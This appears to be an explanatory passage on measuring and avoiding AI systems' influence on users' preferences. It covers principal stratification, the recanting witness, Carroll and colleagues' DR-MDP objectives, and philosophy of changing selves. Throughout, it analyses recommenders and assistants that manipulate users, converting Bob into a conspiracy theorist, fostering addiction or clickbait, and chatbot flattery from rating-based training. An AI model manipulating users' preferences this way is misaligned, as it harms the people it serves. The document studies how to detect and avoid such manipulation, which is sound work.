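Developers can instead give autoplay to some people at random and not to the rest. They then learn what share of people would hold u under each action, and sometimes those shares are enough.

### What a trial leaves open

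Suppose a trial finds that 70% of people hold u after ∅ and 40% after autoplay. The three response types in the worked example fit these results, but so do many other mixtures. Let m be the share of people whom autoplay moves from u to v. The two results then fix the size of every group in terms of m:

| After ∅ | After autoplay | Share | If m = 0.3 | If m = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | u | 0.7 − m | 40% | 10% |
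| u | v | m | 30% | 60% |
| v | u | m − 0.3 | 0% | 30% |
| v | v | 0.6 − m | 30% | 0% |

No share can be negative, so m lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Autoplay may therefore have changed the preferences of anywhere from 30% to 90% of people. A larger trial would not help, because it would only measure the 70% and the 40% more precisely.

In the original example this uncertainty is harmless. An evening of autoplay is worth 0 to u and 10 to v whatever people do afterwards, so its stratified score is 3 for every value of m. But suppose autoplay only starts the series. People who end up holding u switch it off and practise, which is worth 5 to u and 0 to v. People who end up holding v watch, which is worth 0 to u and 10 to v. Taking the four groups in order, the stratified score of autoplay is

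(0.7 − m) × 5 + m × 0 + (m − 0.3) × 0 + (0.6 − m) × 10 = 9.5 − 15m

Autoplay scores 5.0 if m is 0.3 and 0.5 if m is 0.6. Lessons score 4.5 in both cases, so autoplay is better if m is below one third and worse if it is above, and the trial cannot show which is true. A cautious developer might still choose lessons, because they would score at most 0.5 points less than autoplay, while autoplay could score 4 points less than lessons.

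An extra assumption can settle the matter. If autoplay never moves anyone from v to u, the third group is empty, m is 0.3, and autoplay scores half a point higher than lessons. Statisticians call this a monotonicity assumption. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* uses one in a study of telecare, assuming that nobody who would survive without telecare would die with it. That is plausible for a service designed to improve well-being, but less so for autoplay, which may irritate some people so much that they go back to the piano. If 4% of people reacted this way, m would be 0.34, autoplay would score 4.4, and lessons would score higher.

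Monotonicity also tells us less about individuals than about group sizes. Anyone who holds u after autoplay would have held u under ∅, and anyone who holds v after ∅ would have held v after autoplay. But the people who hold v after autoplay include both converts and those who would have held v anyway. Under the earlier calculation, such a person has a 50% chance of being a convert. Without monotonicity, the chance is m/0.6, which can range from 50% to 100%.

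Developers can sometimes narrow the range of possible values for m by collecting information about participants before the trial starts. Suppose half the participants own a piano. All of the owners hold u after ∅ and 20% do after autoplay, so autoplay must have moved 80% of them from u to v. Among non-owners, 40% hold u after ∅ and 60% do after autoplay, so autoplay moved between 0% and 40% of them from u to v. The overall figures are still 70% and 40%, but m must now be between 0.4 and 0.6. Autoplay therefore scores at most 3.5, and lessons score higher. Monotonicity also fails, because more non-owners hold u after autoplay than after ∅.

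### Principal stratification

Medical statisticians face this problem when they want to compare treatments among people who are alike in something that happens after treatment begins, such as catching an infection. Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, pointed out that the standard ways of adjusting for such variables don't estimate causal effects. In the worked example, a researcher might compare people who hold u after autoplay with people who hold u after ∅. These groups contain different kinds of people, because everyone in the autoplay group would hold u under any action, but three sevenths of the ∅ group hold it only because nobody autoplayed series for them.

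Frangakis and Rubin proposed grouping people by the values the variable would take under each treatment. These groups are called principal strata, and the four rows of the table above are the principal strata for preference. The treatment a person receives does not affect which stratum they belong to, so a comparison of treatments within a stratum is a causal comparison.

Armstrong sorts worlds more coarsely, using only the preference that ∅ would yield, so his group for u combines the top two rows. A trial can estimate the size of that group, which is the 70% who hold u after ∅. But it may not show how autoplay turns out for the people in the group, because that depends on how many of them autoplay converts.

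The two methods also have different purposes. A statistician usually reports an effect within one stratum, while Armstrong adds up the results for every stratum to score an action. In *Simplified explanation of stratification*, the AI can find out which stratum it is in by looking at the paper before it acts, because the text stays the same unless someone changes it. The AI has nothing similar to check for a preference that would have formed over the next month.

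### Pearl's critique and the replies

Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, objected that researchers who group people into strata by how they respond had started to treat effects within strata as the only legitimate ones and were changing their questions to fit. He accepted the grouping itself, which he had used since the 1990s. He also accepted that a stratum can be the real subject of a question, as when doctors ask how a treatment affects those who would survive with or without it.

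Pearl's main example was the direct effect, the part of a treatment's effect that doesn't pass through an intermediate variable. Donald Rubin had defined it using only people for whom the treatment doesn't change that variable. Pearl objected that, under this definition, the direct effect of a grandfather's income on a child's education exists only in families where the income didn't affect the father's education.

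In the original worked example, Rubin's definition would leave out the middle group, whose preference autoplay changes. Among the remaining 70%, autoplay beats doing nothing by (0.4 × (−2) + 0.3 × 8) / 0.7, or about 2.3 points. The path-specific effect includes the middle group, valued by the preference they would have had without autoplay, and is 1 point.

The underlying disagreement is about which counterfactuals make sense. Frangakis and Rubin avoided counterfactuals that set the intermediate variable to a chosen value, because the studies they had in mind didn't control that variable directly. Nobody can directly set a person's preference either, so someone who shares their caution may doubt that a path-specific score means anything. Pearl replied that causal pathways don't depend on whether we have the technology to manipulate a variable.

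The responses to Pearl were mixed. Joffe (2011), in *Principal Stratification and Attribution Prohibition*, thought the basic insights were sound but people had taken them too far. He thought it right to be careful about attributing effects to a variable when the counterfactuals are ill-defined. Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on "Principal Stratification -- a Goal or a Tool?" by Judea Pearl*, defended some uses of principal stratification in vaccine research, arguing that some effects of a vaccine after infection are of scientific interest. They conceded that another stratum-based measure, used to judge whether an immune marker can stand in for protection, is not of ultimate interest, but still found it useful for choosing which markers to study in early trials.

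Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, went further than Pearl and argued that analysis by principal strata is meaningful only in rare cases with strong functional dependence. The worked example has this dependence because it gives each person a definite preference under each action. If autoplay changes a person's preference on some evenings but not others, purely by chance, there may be no fact about which row of the table they belong to.

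Statisticians still disagree about estimating effects in groups defined by counterfactual outcomes. At a panel published as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, they discussed measuring an HIV vaccine's effect on viral load among people who would become infected whether or not they were vaccinated. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that nobody knows who these people are, or who they will be in the next population, and that behaviour often changes once a trial's results come out. Devan Mehrotra, who had used this kind of analysis as the main one in a landmark trial, was uncomfortable with the suggestion that people should avoid the method. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that such groups may be small or even empty, and that estimating effects within them requires assumptions that no real experiment could refute.

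Pearl's criticism is persuasive when an assistant has to choose one action for everybody, because it then needs a score that covers the whole population. But someone investigating whether the assistant has manipulated its users has good reason to care about one stratum, the people it moved from u to v, although the investigator would still not know how large that stratum is.

### The recanting witness

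The range for m is an example of a general limit. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) call a quantity identifiable from experiments if every model with the same causal graph and the same experimental results gives it the same value. They use two small models as a counterexample to prove that the joint response of one variable to two different treatments is not identifiable.

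In both models, two thirds of people have preference u without treatment and one third have it with treatment, while everyone else has preference v. In the first model, the treatment changes everyone's preference, with two thirds moving from u to v and one third from v to u. In the second, it moves one third from u to v and leaves the rest unchanged. The two models give the same results in every possible experiment.

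Their main theorem shows when this problem affects a path-specific effect. It looks for a variable R with three properties:

- a path that counts runs from the action to R
- a path that counts runs from R to the outcome
- a path that the designers have excluded also runs from R to the outcome

Avin and colleagues call R a recanting witness because along one path it has to take the value it would have after the action, and along another the value it would have after the default. No set of experiments can identify the effect if the graph contains such a variable. Otherwise, experiments can identify it, provided that no hidden factor influences more than one variable in the graph.

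One example involves the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also leads doctors to give antibiotics, which affect survival too. Suppose researchers want the effect of AZT on survival with antibiotic use held at the level it would have had without AZT. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because its direct path to survival is part of that effect and its path through antibiotics isn't, so researchers can't identify the effect. They can identify the corresponding effect with painkiller use held fixed instead. In the model, headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so no path from headaches to survival is part of that effect.

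In the version of the worked example where people can switch the series off, preference is a recanting witness for the stratified score. It affects the score through what people do, which depends on their preference after the action, and through the standard for judging the evening, which is their preference under ∅, so the score contains m. The path-specific score has no recanting witness because it uses the preference under ∅ in both places. Pianists practise and viewers watch, so autoplay scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5. This can be calculated from the trial alone, but it is the score for an evening on which nobody has been converted.

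This advantage disappears when the AI's actions have effects over several steps. Suppose tonight's piano lesson improves someone's skill, which makes tomorrow's practice more enjoyable. Greater skill may also strengthen the person's preference for the piano the day after that. The designers want to count the first effect but not the second. Skill is then a recanting witness, since the calculation needs the same person's skill both with and without the lesson. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* acknowledges that, beyond one time step, experiments cannot identify the effects its method uses.

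Farquhar and colleagues answer that further assumptions can make the effects identifiable, such as that certain counterfactual variables are independent of each other. Designers can build this independence into a simulation. Milder assumptions may still give bounds on the effects. Their three methods for estimating the delicate state also remove the incentive to control it, even when the estimates are wrong. But an assistant with bad estimates might serve preferences that people would never have had.

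Avin and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise in linear models. If a lesson adds the same amount to everyone's skill and each unit of skill always has the same effects, averages are enough. People who learn at different speeds, or stop enjoying practice once it becomes easy, don't fit such a model.

Another option is to ask a question that an experiment could answer. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory that needs neither nested counterfactuals nor interventions on the intermediate variable. It splits a treatment into parts that a future trial could assign separately. If cliffhangers make people want more series, for example, the developers could test a version of autoplay without them. This works only if they can find a part that changes preferences and does nothing else. The theory generally agrees closely with the nested counterfactual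 approach, but the two can disagree when there is a recanting witness.

### Learning how preferences change

Developers can also estimate counterfactual preferences with a model of their users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* trains such a model on records of what recommenders showed users and what the users chose.

1. A neural network reads a user's history and gives a probability for each preference the user might have next.
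2. A fixed choice model converts these preferences into predicted choices. Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit what users really chose.
3. To test a new recommender, the developers simulate a user's next choice, add it to the history and repeat.

In the choice model, the probability of picking an item is proportional to exp(β × fit), where "fit" measures how well the item matches the person's preference and a larger β makes choices less random. The method assumes this link between preferences and choices, and it needs some such assumption because behaviour alone doesn't determine preferences.

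Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and all users began near 130 degrees. Users tended to adopt preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Their choices were less random in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users there. The data consisted of 10,000 ten-step histories, with 7,500 used for training. The network predicted users' next preferences almost as well as a method that knew the true equations, and roughly predicted how preferences would develop under a random recommender.

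To discourage manipulation, the researchers changed what the recommender maximised. They added up the value of users' choices under three sets of preferences: the ones users actually had, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have had with a random recommender. The results for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on the simulated users themselves were:

| Objective | Actual preferences | Starting preferences | Random-recommender preferences | Sum |
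|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| All three values | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Under the new objective, the recommender lost about 30% of its engagement, but users chose things they would also have valued without its influence. The size of this trade-off is more informative than the rise in the sum, which was expected because the second recommender was trained to maximise it.

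These figures rely on the true equations, which developers of a real service wouldn't have. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the training and evaluation with the learned model. The ranking of the recommenders stayed the same, but some of the estimates were far off. For the engagement-only recommender, the learned model estimated the value under random-recommender preferences at 1.48, but the true value was −1.83. For the recommender with the combined objective, the estimate was 4.41 and the true value was 4.43.

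The method was thus least accurate about the recommender that most needed checking. A developer could have used its estimates to tell which of the two was better, but not whether the first was harming users by their counterfactual preferences, because that estimate had the wrong sign. The error may have arisen because a manipulative recommender leads users into situations that are rare in the training data, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

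Another difficulty would remain even with better predictions. The measure values the choices users make under one recommender by the preferences they would form under another. The result generally depends on how those choices and preferences are related within the same person, as the score 9.5 − 15m does. Histories in which each user meets only one recommender at a time don't show this relationship, so the modeller has to make an assumption about it, for example that the two futures are independent given the user's history.

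Carroll and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They designed the simulation so that manipulating users would benefit a recommender, which may not be true of every real service. Real preferences also change through beliefs about the world, and learning these effects might take far more varied data. When they gave the method a wrong choice model, it predicted users' choices less accurately, so poor predictions could warn that the choice model is wrong. There would be no such warning if two choice models predicted behaviour equally well but implied different preferences.

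### Finding people the AI has not influenced

All these estimates need data about life under ∅, and a platform can collect some by keeping a random group of users off its algorithm, as Twitter did when it introduced its ranked timeline in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021) used this group to measure how much the ranking amplified politicians' posts, and found that it favoured the mainstream right over the left in six of the seven countries studied. The study measured what people saw rather than how their preferences changed, but surveys of such a group could show how preferences develop over years without the ranking, which experiments lasting a few weeks cannot.

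People in the comparison group can be influenced by friends outside it. If autoplay gets a pianist's duet partner watching series every evening, the pianist may give up the piano too, even though the assistant never autoplayed anything for the pianist. Suppose this lowers the share holding u in the comparison group from 70% to 58%. Under the original stratified score, the score for lessons would fall to 0.58 × 6 + 0.42 × 1 = 3.9 and the score for autoplay would rise to 0.42 × 10 = 4.2. Autoplay would now score higher because it had indirectly changed the comparison group, which was meant to show people's preferences without it.

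Developers could reduce this problem by assigning whole towns or groups of friends to the same version, but they would then have fewer independent units to compare, and no group is fully separate when a service is used worldwide. Writers and musicians also adapt their work to the algorithms that distribute it, so even people with a chronological feed read posts written with the ranking in mind.

Once nearly everyone uses an AI assistant, there may be few non-users left to compare them with. Those who remain are likely to be unusual in other ways, so their preferences are a poor guide to what users would have wanted without AI assistants. Surveys taken before the assistants spread avoid this problem, but they miss any changes in preferences since then.

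Some participants will also stop using the service during the trial. The developers could analyse only the people who would keep using it whichever version they were given, but those people form another principal stratum. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* discusses this problem for psychological and other treatments delivered over the internet. Researchers can't observe whether someone would complete each treatment if assigned to it, so they have to rely on untestable assumptions. It can be hard even to say what counts as completing an online programme.

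### Asking can change the answer

Even with a good comparison group, developers still have to find out what its members prefer, and asking them may change their preferences. A question about playing the piano may remind someone that they meant to practise, and if they say they prefer it, they may then want to live up to their answer. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* acknowledges a related problem with using choices as evidence of preferences. Its method assumes that people have definite preferences, but research in psychology suggests that acting can create preferences as well as reveal them.

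A trial can test for part of this effect by surveying a random half of each group at the start and everyone at the end. If 76% of the people who took the opening survey hold u after ∅, compared with 70% of those who didn't, the survey has probably moved some of them towards the piano. The 70% is then the better estimate of how many people would hold u under ∅ in ordinary use. The effect may also differ between groups. If the opening survey made people more resistant to autoplay, a trial that gave it to everyone would underestimate how often autoplay converts people in ordinary use.

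The final question is harder to check because the people who never hear it give no answer. The developers could instead record how often people practise, but they would then have to infer preferences from behaviour again. They could also ask the people who had autoplay what they would have wanted without it, but autoplay may already have changed those people's memories and opinions of the piano.

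## Which of a person's successive preferences an AI should serve

Suppose developers overcame all these difficulties and knew every preference a person might come to have, what the person would value under each one, and how likely each action is to produce it. They would still have to decide which preference the assistant should serve. For example, autoplay might turn a pianist into a viewer. The pianist ranks lessons first and series last before the change, and reverses that ranking afterwards. Further measurement cannot determine which ranking the developers should use.

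People face the same problem in their own lives, and economists and philosophers were writing about it long before anyone trained a recommender.

### Choosing for one's later selves

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked why people make plans and then abandon them without having learnt anything new. Suppose a woman can spend Friday watching series, which is worth 10 to her that day, or practising so that she can perform for friends on Saturday, which is worth 15 to her on Saturday. She discounts each reward by dividing it by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday, watching is worth 10/5 = 2 and performing is worth 15/6 = 2.5, so she plans to practise. On Friday, watching is worth 10 and performing is worth 15/2 = 7.5, so she watches series instead.

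Strotz showed that plans stay consistent only under exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Anyone who discounts differently can either commit themselves in advance, for example by lending the television to a neighbour until Saturday, or choose only among plans they will still want to carry out when the time comes. An assistant could serve as the commitment device, as Alice intended when she asked hers to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. But Carroll and colleagues point out that Strotz attributed changes of plan to discounting and kept people's underlying preferences fixed. Later economic work on self-control mostly studied cases such as smoking, where it seems clear which self is right.

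The answer is less clear in a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). When he was young, a man wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later lost the desire. Now he has no interest in poetry. Most people would say he has no reason to write poems for his younger self's sake. Yet many of them also think he should save for a retirement he doesn't care about yet, so they have to explain why future desires count and past ones don't. Parfit doubted that anyone could evaluate a life from no particular time, because people always judge from some point within it.

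The philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) added a second difficulty, which she called transformative experiences. Someone who has never had a child can't know what it will be like, or what they will come to care about as a parent. Paul concluded that people have no rational basis for choices that change them in this way. Even if the would-be parent knew all their future preferences in advance, they would still have to choose whether to judge by those or by the ones they have now.

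Richard Pettigrew, in *choosing for changing selves i*, a short account of his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes facing this choice when he was deciding whether to adopt a child. His answer was to treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. Each self has a local utility function, U, which gives its own values. The person combines these into a global utility function, G, by taking a weighted average:

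G(o) = α1 × U1(o) + α2 × U2(o) + … + αn × Un(o)

Here o is an outcome and the weights α add up to 1. The person then uses their present beliefs to choose the action with the highest expected G.

A member of the middle group in the worked example holds u now and will hold v if the assistant autoplays series. Lessons are worth 6 to both her present and later selves. Autoplay is worth 0 to her present self and 10 to her later self, so its global value is 10α, where α is the weight of the later self. Autoplay therefore has the higher global value if α is above 0.6. A young person who weighted every year of her life equally would give her later self a weight well above 0.6.

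The main objection is that the formula doesn't specify the weights, and reasonable weights can produce unreasonable plans. Carroll and colleagues warn that people who reassess their weights at each decision may not stick to their plans. Suppose the woman always gives her present self a weight of 0.7. Tonight she considers what to do next month if she has become a viewer by then. Lessons score 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5 and autoplay scores 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she plans to return to the piano. Next month v has the weight of 0.7. Lessons now score 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5 and autoplay scores 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she stays with her series. Pettigrew's formula was meant to reconcile her successive selves, but with these weights it reproduces the reversal Strotz described.

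Carroll and colleagues also question whether the weights can be separated from the utilities. A person's current preferences may already include a view about how much their later satisfaction should count, in which case the formula counts that view twice. The weighted average assumes, too, that one self's 6 and another self's 10 are on a common scale. Carroll and colleagues still think Pettigrew made significant progress, but Paul, who reviewed his book, was not convinced.

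### A decision model with changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues extend a standard model of repeated decisions, the Markov decision process or MDP. An MDP has states of the world, actions, probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and one fixed reward function. Their dynamic reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible preferences, each written θ
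- A, the AI's possible actions
- T(s(t+1), θ(t+1) | s(t), θ(t), a(t)), the probability of the next state and the next preference
- R_θ(s(t), a(t), s(t+1)), the reward that preference θ assigns to a step

The model lets us evaluate any step by any of the person's preferences, including preferences they don't hold at that step. It can therefore represent someone who would hate to be manipulated into contentment, even though they would be content afterwards.

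A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every preference the person could come to have. The designers then have to decide which of those preferences count, a decision they can avoid if one policy is best by all of them.

Influence means a departure from the course that preferences would take if the AI did nothing. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ(0), θ(1), … | π) ≠ P(θ(0), θ(1), … | ∅)

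An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. Unlike an instrumental control incentive, this includes influence that is only a side effect. For example, an AI rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible gains nothing by changing anyone's preferences, but it has an incentive for influence in this sense if random actions change them.

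Bob, the man whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist, shows how preferences can conflict. His full rewards for each step are:

| Judged by | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's natural preference | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's influenced preference | −100 | 100 |

If the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories, he has the influenced preference at the next step, and if it does nothing, he returns to the natural one. Under the natural preference, the best policy is never to show them, even after Bob has come to like them, while under the influenced preference it is always to show them, even after he has recovered. No policy is best under both preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

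If each step counts as Bob judges it at the time, conspiracy theories score higher than doing nothing over any horizon longer than two steps. Over three steps, they score 100 and doing nothing scores 30.

Judging everything by Bob's original preference can go wrong, as Carroll and colleagues show by adapting Parfit's example of a poet. In their version, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he is living as a poet, he dislikes the life and gives each further step a reward of −10. An assistant that serves his original preference will make him a poet and keep encouraging him, however miserable he becomes.

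Stratification leads to the same recommendation. Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so his counterfactual preference is also for poetry. Serving a preference can therefore require actions that destroy it. Carroll and colleagues consider this outcome undesirable, though someone who thinks a vocation can be worth a lifetime of unhappiness might disagree.

### Eight objectives

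Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have in a DR-MDP. In the table, R(θ, t) is the reward that preference θ assigns to step t, and H is the number of steps.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ_t R(θ(t), t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Pays the AI to create preferences that are easy to satisfy |
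| Final reward | Σ_t R(θ(H), t) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores all objections made before the influence |
| Initial reward | Σ_t R(θ(0), t) | Changed preferences earn the AI nothing | Locks people in, or makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ(t) = θ under ∅) × R(θ, t) | People should be free to change as they would have without the AI | Gives no credit for improving on that course, and fails Derek |
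| Constrained real-time reward | Σ_t R(θ(t), t), using only policies that leave the course of preferences as under ∅ | Without influence, real-time reward seems safe | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | R(θ(t), t) for the next step only | An AI that ignores the future can't plan to exploit it | Some influence pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ_t R(θ*, t) for a chosen preference θ* | One preference is the right one | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it may destroy it |
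| ParetoUD | Total reward at least as high as under ∅ by every θ, with no such policy better by one θ and as good by the rest | Nobody's preference should count the AI as a harm | Often permits only inaction |

Developers could score the worked example by people's initial, natural or resulting preferences. Initially, 90% of people hold u. Natural preferences give the stratified scores from earlier, and resulting preferences give the naive ones.

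| Judged by | Lessons | Autoplay | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 2 |
| Natural preferences | 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Resulting preferences | 4.5 | 6 | 2 |

Initial and natural preferences both favour lessons, but lessons score higher by initial preferences because the 20% who lost interest with age still count as pianists. An assistant that serves initial preferences would book lessons for these people long after they had stopped wanting them.

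Lock-in is worse when the initial preference is harmful. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it. Asking him again later may not help, because by then the chatbot may have taught him to give the same answer. Likewise, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him one and convert him again if he recovers by chance.

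Natural shifts reward avoids lock-in by letting preferences change as they would have without the AI, though estimating those shifts for real people is hard. Unlike stratification, the formula uses only the probability of each preference under ∅ and doesn't require working out which preference would have gone with a particular person's outcome.

Constrained real-time reward also does well in the worked example. It rules out autoplay, which changes preferences, and permits lessons, which don't. But few real activities leave preferences exactly as they were. If lessons made even a handful of people fonder of the piano, the constraint would forbid lessons too.

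The ParetoUD criterion requires a policy to be both Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable, and it can permit an AI to influence a person's preferences. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all rank staying undecided as the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career, though the criterion doesn't determine which.

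In the worked example, lessons are worth 1 under v and autoplay is worth 0 under u, both less than the 2 for doing nothing. An assistant that has to do the same thing every evening can therefore only do nothing. But if it alternates, the average evening is worth (6 + 0)/2 = 3 under u and (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 under v, both above 2. Any mixture of lessons and autoplay passes if autoplay takes up between one ninth and two thirds of evenings. If a single evening of autoplay is enough to convert the middle group, all these mixtures convert it, so even a policy that does at least as well as doing nothing under every preference may change what people want.

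ParetoUD doesn't require comparing the strengths of u and v, but it gives every reachable preference a veto, including preferences that only manipulation could produce. If the assistant could also talk people into a third preference, only for being left alone, that preference would rule out every mixture, even if nobody ever held it.

Developers have mostly not chosen among these objectives deliberately. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual chatbot training resembles final reward, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. If each response counts as one step, the same training also resembles myopic reward. Both comparisons rely on strong simplifications, and raters often judge conversations they took no part in. But the comparisons fit the flattery researchers have observed in chatbots, since a response that wins the reader over by any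 means gets a better rating.

### How far ahead the AI plans

An AI that planned only a step or two ahead would leave Bob alone, so a short planning horizon looks like a cheap safeguard. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this intuition for real-time reward. It covers cases with finitely many states, no randomness and just two preferences, in which the AI can convert a person from the first preference to the second but never back. Let r̄ be the average reward per step in the long run. If some policy satisfies

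r̄(after conversion) − max r̄(without conversion) > ε

for a positive ε, then over a long enough horizon every best policy converts the person.

The proof constructs a policy that converts the person as soon as possible and then acts to achieve the high average. The steps before conversion may lower the policy's total, but their number is fixed, so they don't affect the long-run average. Over a long enough horizon, the policy's total exceeds that of any policy that never converts the person by more than ε times the number of steps.

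For a pianist in the middle group, lessons earn 6 every evening. Autoplay earns 0 on the first evening and 10 on each later one. Over two evenings lessons win by 12 to 10, and over three autoplay wins by 20 to 18. The gap of 4 points per evening then keeps growing. (Bob's case falls outside the theorem, because he recovers whenever the AI does nothing, but the arithmetic is similar.)

Maximising real-time reward can lead an AI to influence a person even when doing nothing rates higher under both their original and their influenced preferences. Suppose a person's original preference gives 5 to doing nothing and 0 to an influencing action, while the preference that the action produces gives 25 and 20. Doing nothing rates 5 points higher under both, but the influenced person rates each option 20 points higher than before, which gives the AI a reason to influence them. Over three steps, doing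 nothing gives a total reward of 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

Someone who favours real-time reward could reply that the numbers must be wrong. If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should give the first exposure a reward far enough below −100 to outweigh all the later rewards. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. The influenced Bob could respond by raising his own rewards, the natural Bob could then lower his further, and the process would never settle.

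Shortening the horizon doesn't always help, because some influence raises reward immediately. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender can offer a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher reward at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A recommender that maximizes only the next reward therefore offers clickbait, while one with a longer horizon offers news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

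A longer planning horizon may replace one kind of influence with another. A recommender that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also plan far enough ahead that making users addicted increases its reward. The incentive to influence users needn't steadily rise or fall as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues constructed a case in which influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but suboptimal with two to five, optimal with six to fifteen, and suboptimal again from sixteen onwards. They think it very unlikely that real cases switch back and forth more often than this.

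It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube chose videos by the predicted watch time of the user's whole session. That watch time depends partly on what the system recommends next, so choosing the video with the highest prediction is not the single-step decision it looks like. If the developers repeatedly deploy the system and retrain its predictions on the results, each round improves on the last policy, and if the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the best long-term policy. Carroll and colleagues add that in practice predictions are imperfect and users keep changing, so nobody knows how closely deployed systems follow this pattern.

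### Putting the preference into the state

An engineer might object that this is an ordinary decision problem after all. The person's preference could simply be one more feature of the state, like the weather, and a single reward function could take it into account:

R(s(t), θ(t), a(t), s(t+1), θ(t+1))

Carroll and colleagues answer that this formula has two readings. On the first, the AI should judge each step by the preference the person has at that step, so the reward is R_θ(t). This is real-time reward, with all the problems just described, and it ignores θ(t+1), under which the same step may be judged differently. On the second reading, the formula doesn't specify how the reward should depend on the two preferences, so the designers still have to choose.

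Suppose a pianist has been converted to watching series and is spending this evening doing so. A single reward function on the enlarged state could assign the evening 10, because she enjoys it, or 0, because she would have hated the idea a month ago. The mathematics gives no reason to choose one score over the other.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that any objective U(ξ), defined on a whole course of events ξ, can be written as an ordinary reward function. The state has to record everything that has happened so far, and the AI's only reward is U(ξ), given at the end. The engineer is therefore right that one reward function is always enough, but someone has to choose U first, and that means deciding which preferences count.

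### Is there a ninth objective?

Another objective might succeed where these eight fail, and Carroll and colleagues conclude only that a straightforward solution may not exist. They chose the examples and the reward values, and say that readers may disagree with their judgements about which policies are acceptable. An objective that fails in a contrived case could still work well enough in a particular product.

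They do have a more general argument, which uses the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has energy she is glad of them and wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her rewards are identical to Bob's, with "tired" in place of "natural" and "nudge" in place of "show conspiracy theories".

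Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. But their DR-MDPs have identical structures, so any objective that uses only that structure must treat the two alike. This includes Pettigrew's weighted average if the weights are the same for both people. With a weight of α on the original preference, doing nothing scores 10α − 100(1 − α) per step and influence scores −100α + 100(1 − α), so doing nothing is better if α is above 200/310, or about 0.65. To leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, the AI would need a weight above that for Bob and below it for Diana, and this difference would have to reflect something that the rewards leave out.

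The table shows what the best policy does in each example. It omits privileged reward, whose advice depends on the preference the designers choose.

| Objective | Bob | Diana | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts | Nudges | Leaves alone | News until the last step |
| Final | Converts | Nudges | Encourages until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Encourages | Clickbait |
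| Natural shifts | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Encourages | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | News |
| Myopic | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Encourages | Clickbait until the user is disillusioned |
| ParetoUD | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | News |

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid converting Bob, making Derek miserable and serving clickbait. They do so by keeping to the default in all four examples. In the last example, the default is news.

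A critic could reject either of two premises in the argument from Bob and Diana. The first is that the right answer differs between the two cases. Someone who thinks it paternalistic to nudge a person who has asked to be left alone would say the AI should nudge neither of them. The second is that the model contains everything relevant. A fuller model might record that conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs while exercise gives Diana none, and an objective could then treat them differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on what the model omits, but doubt that developers could list every relevant fact for a system as open-ended as a social media feed.

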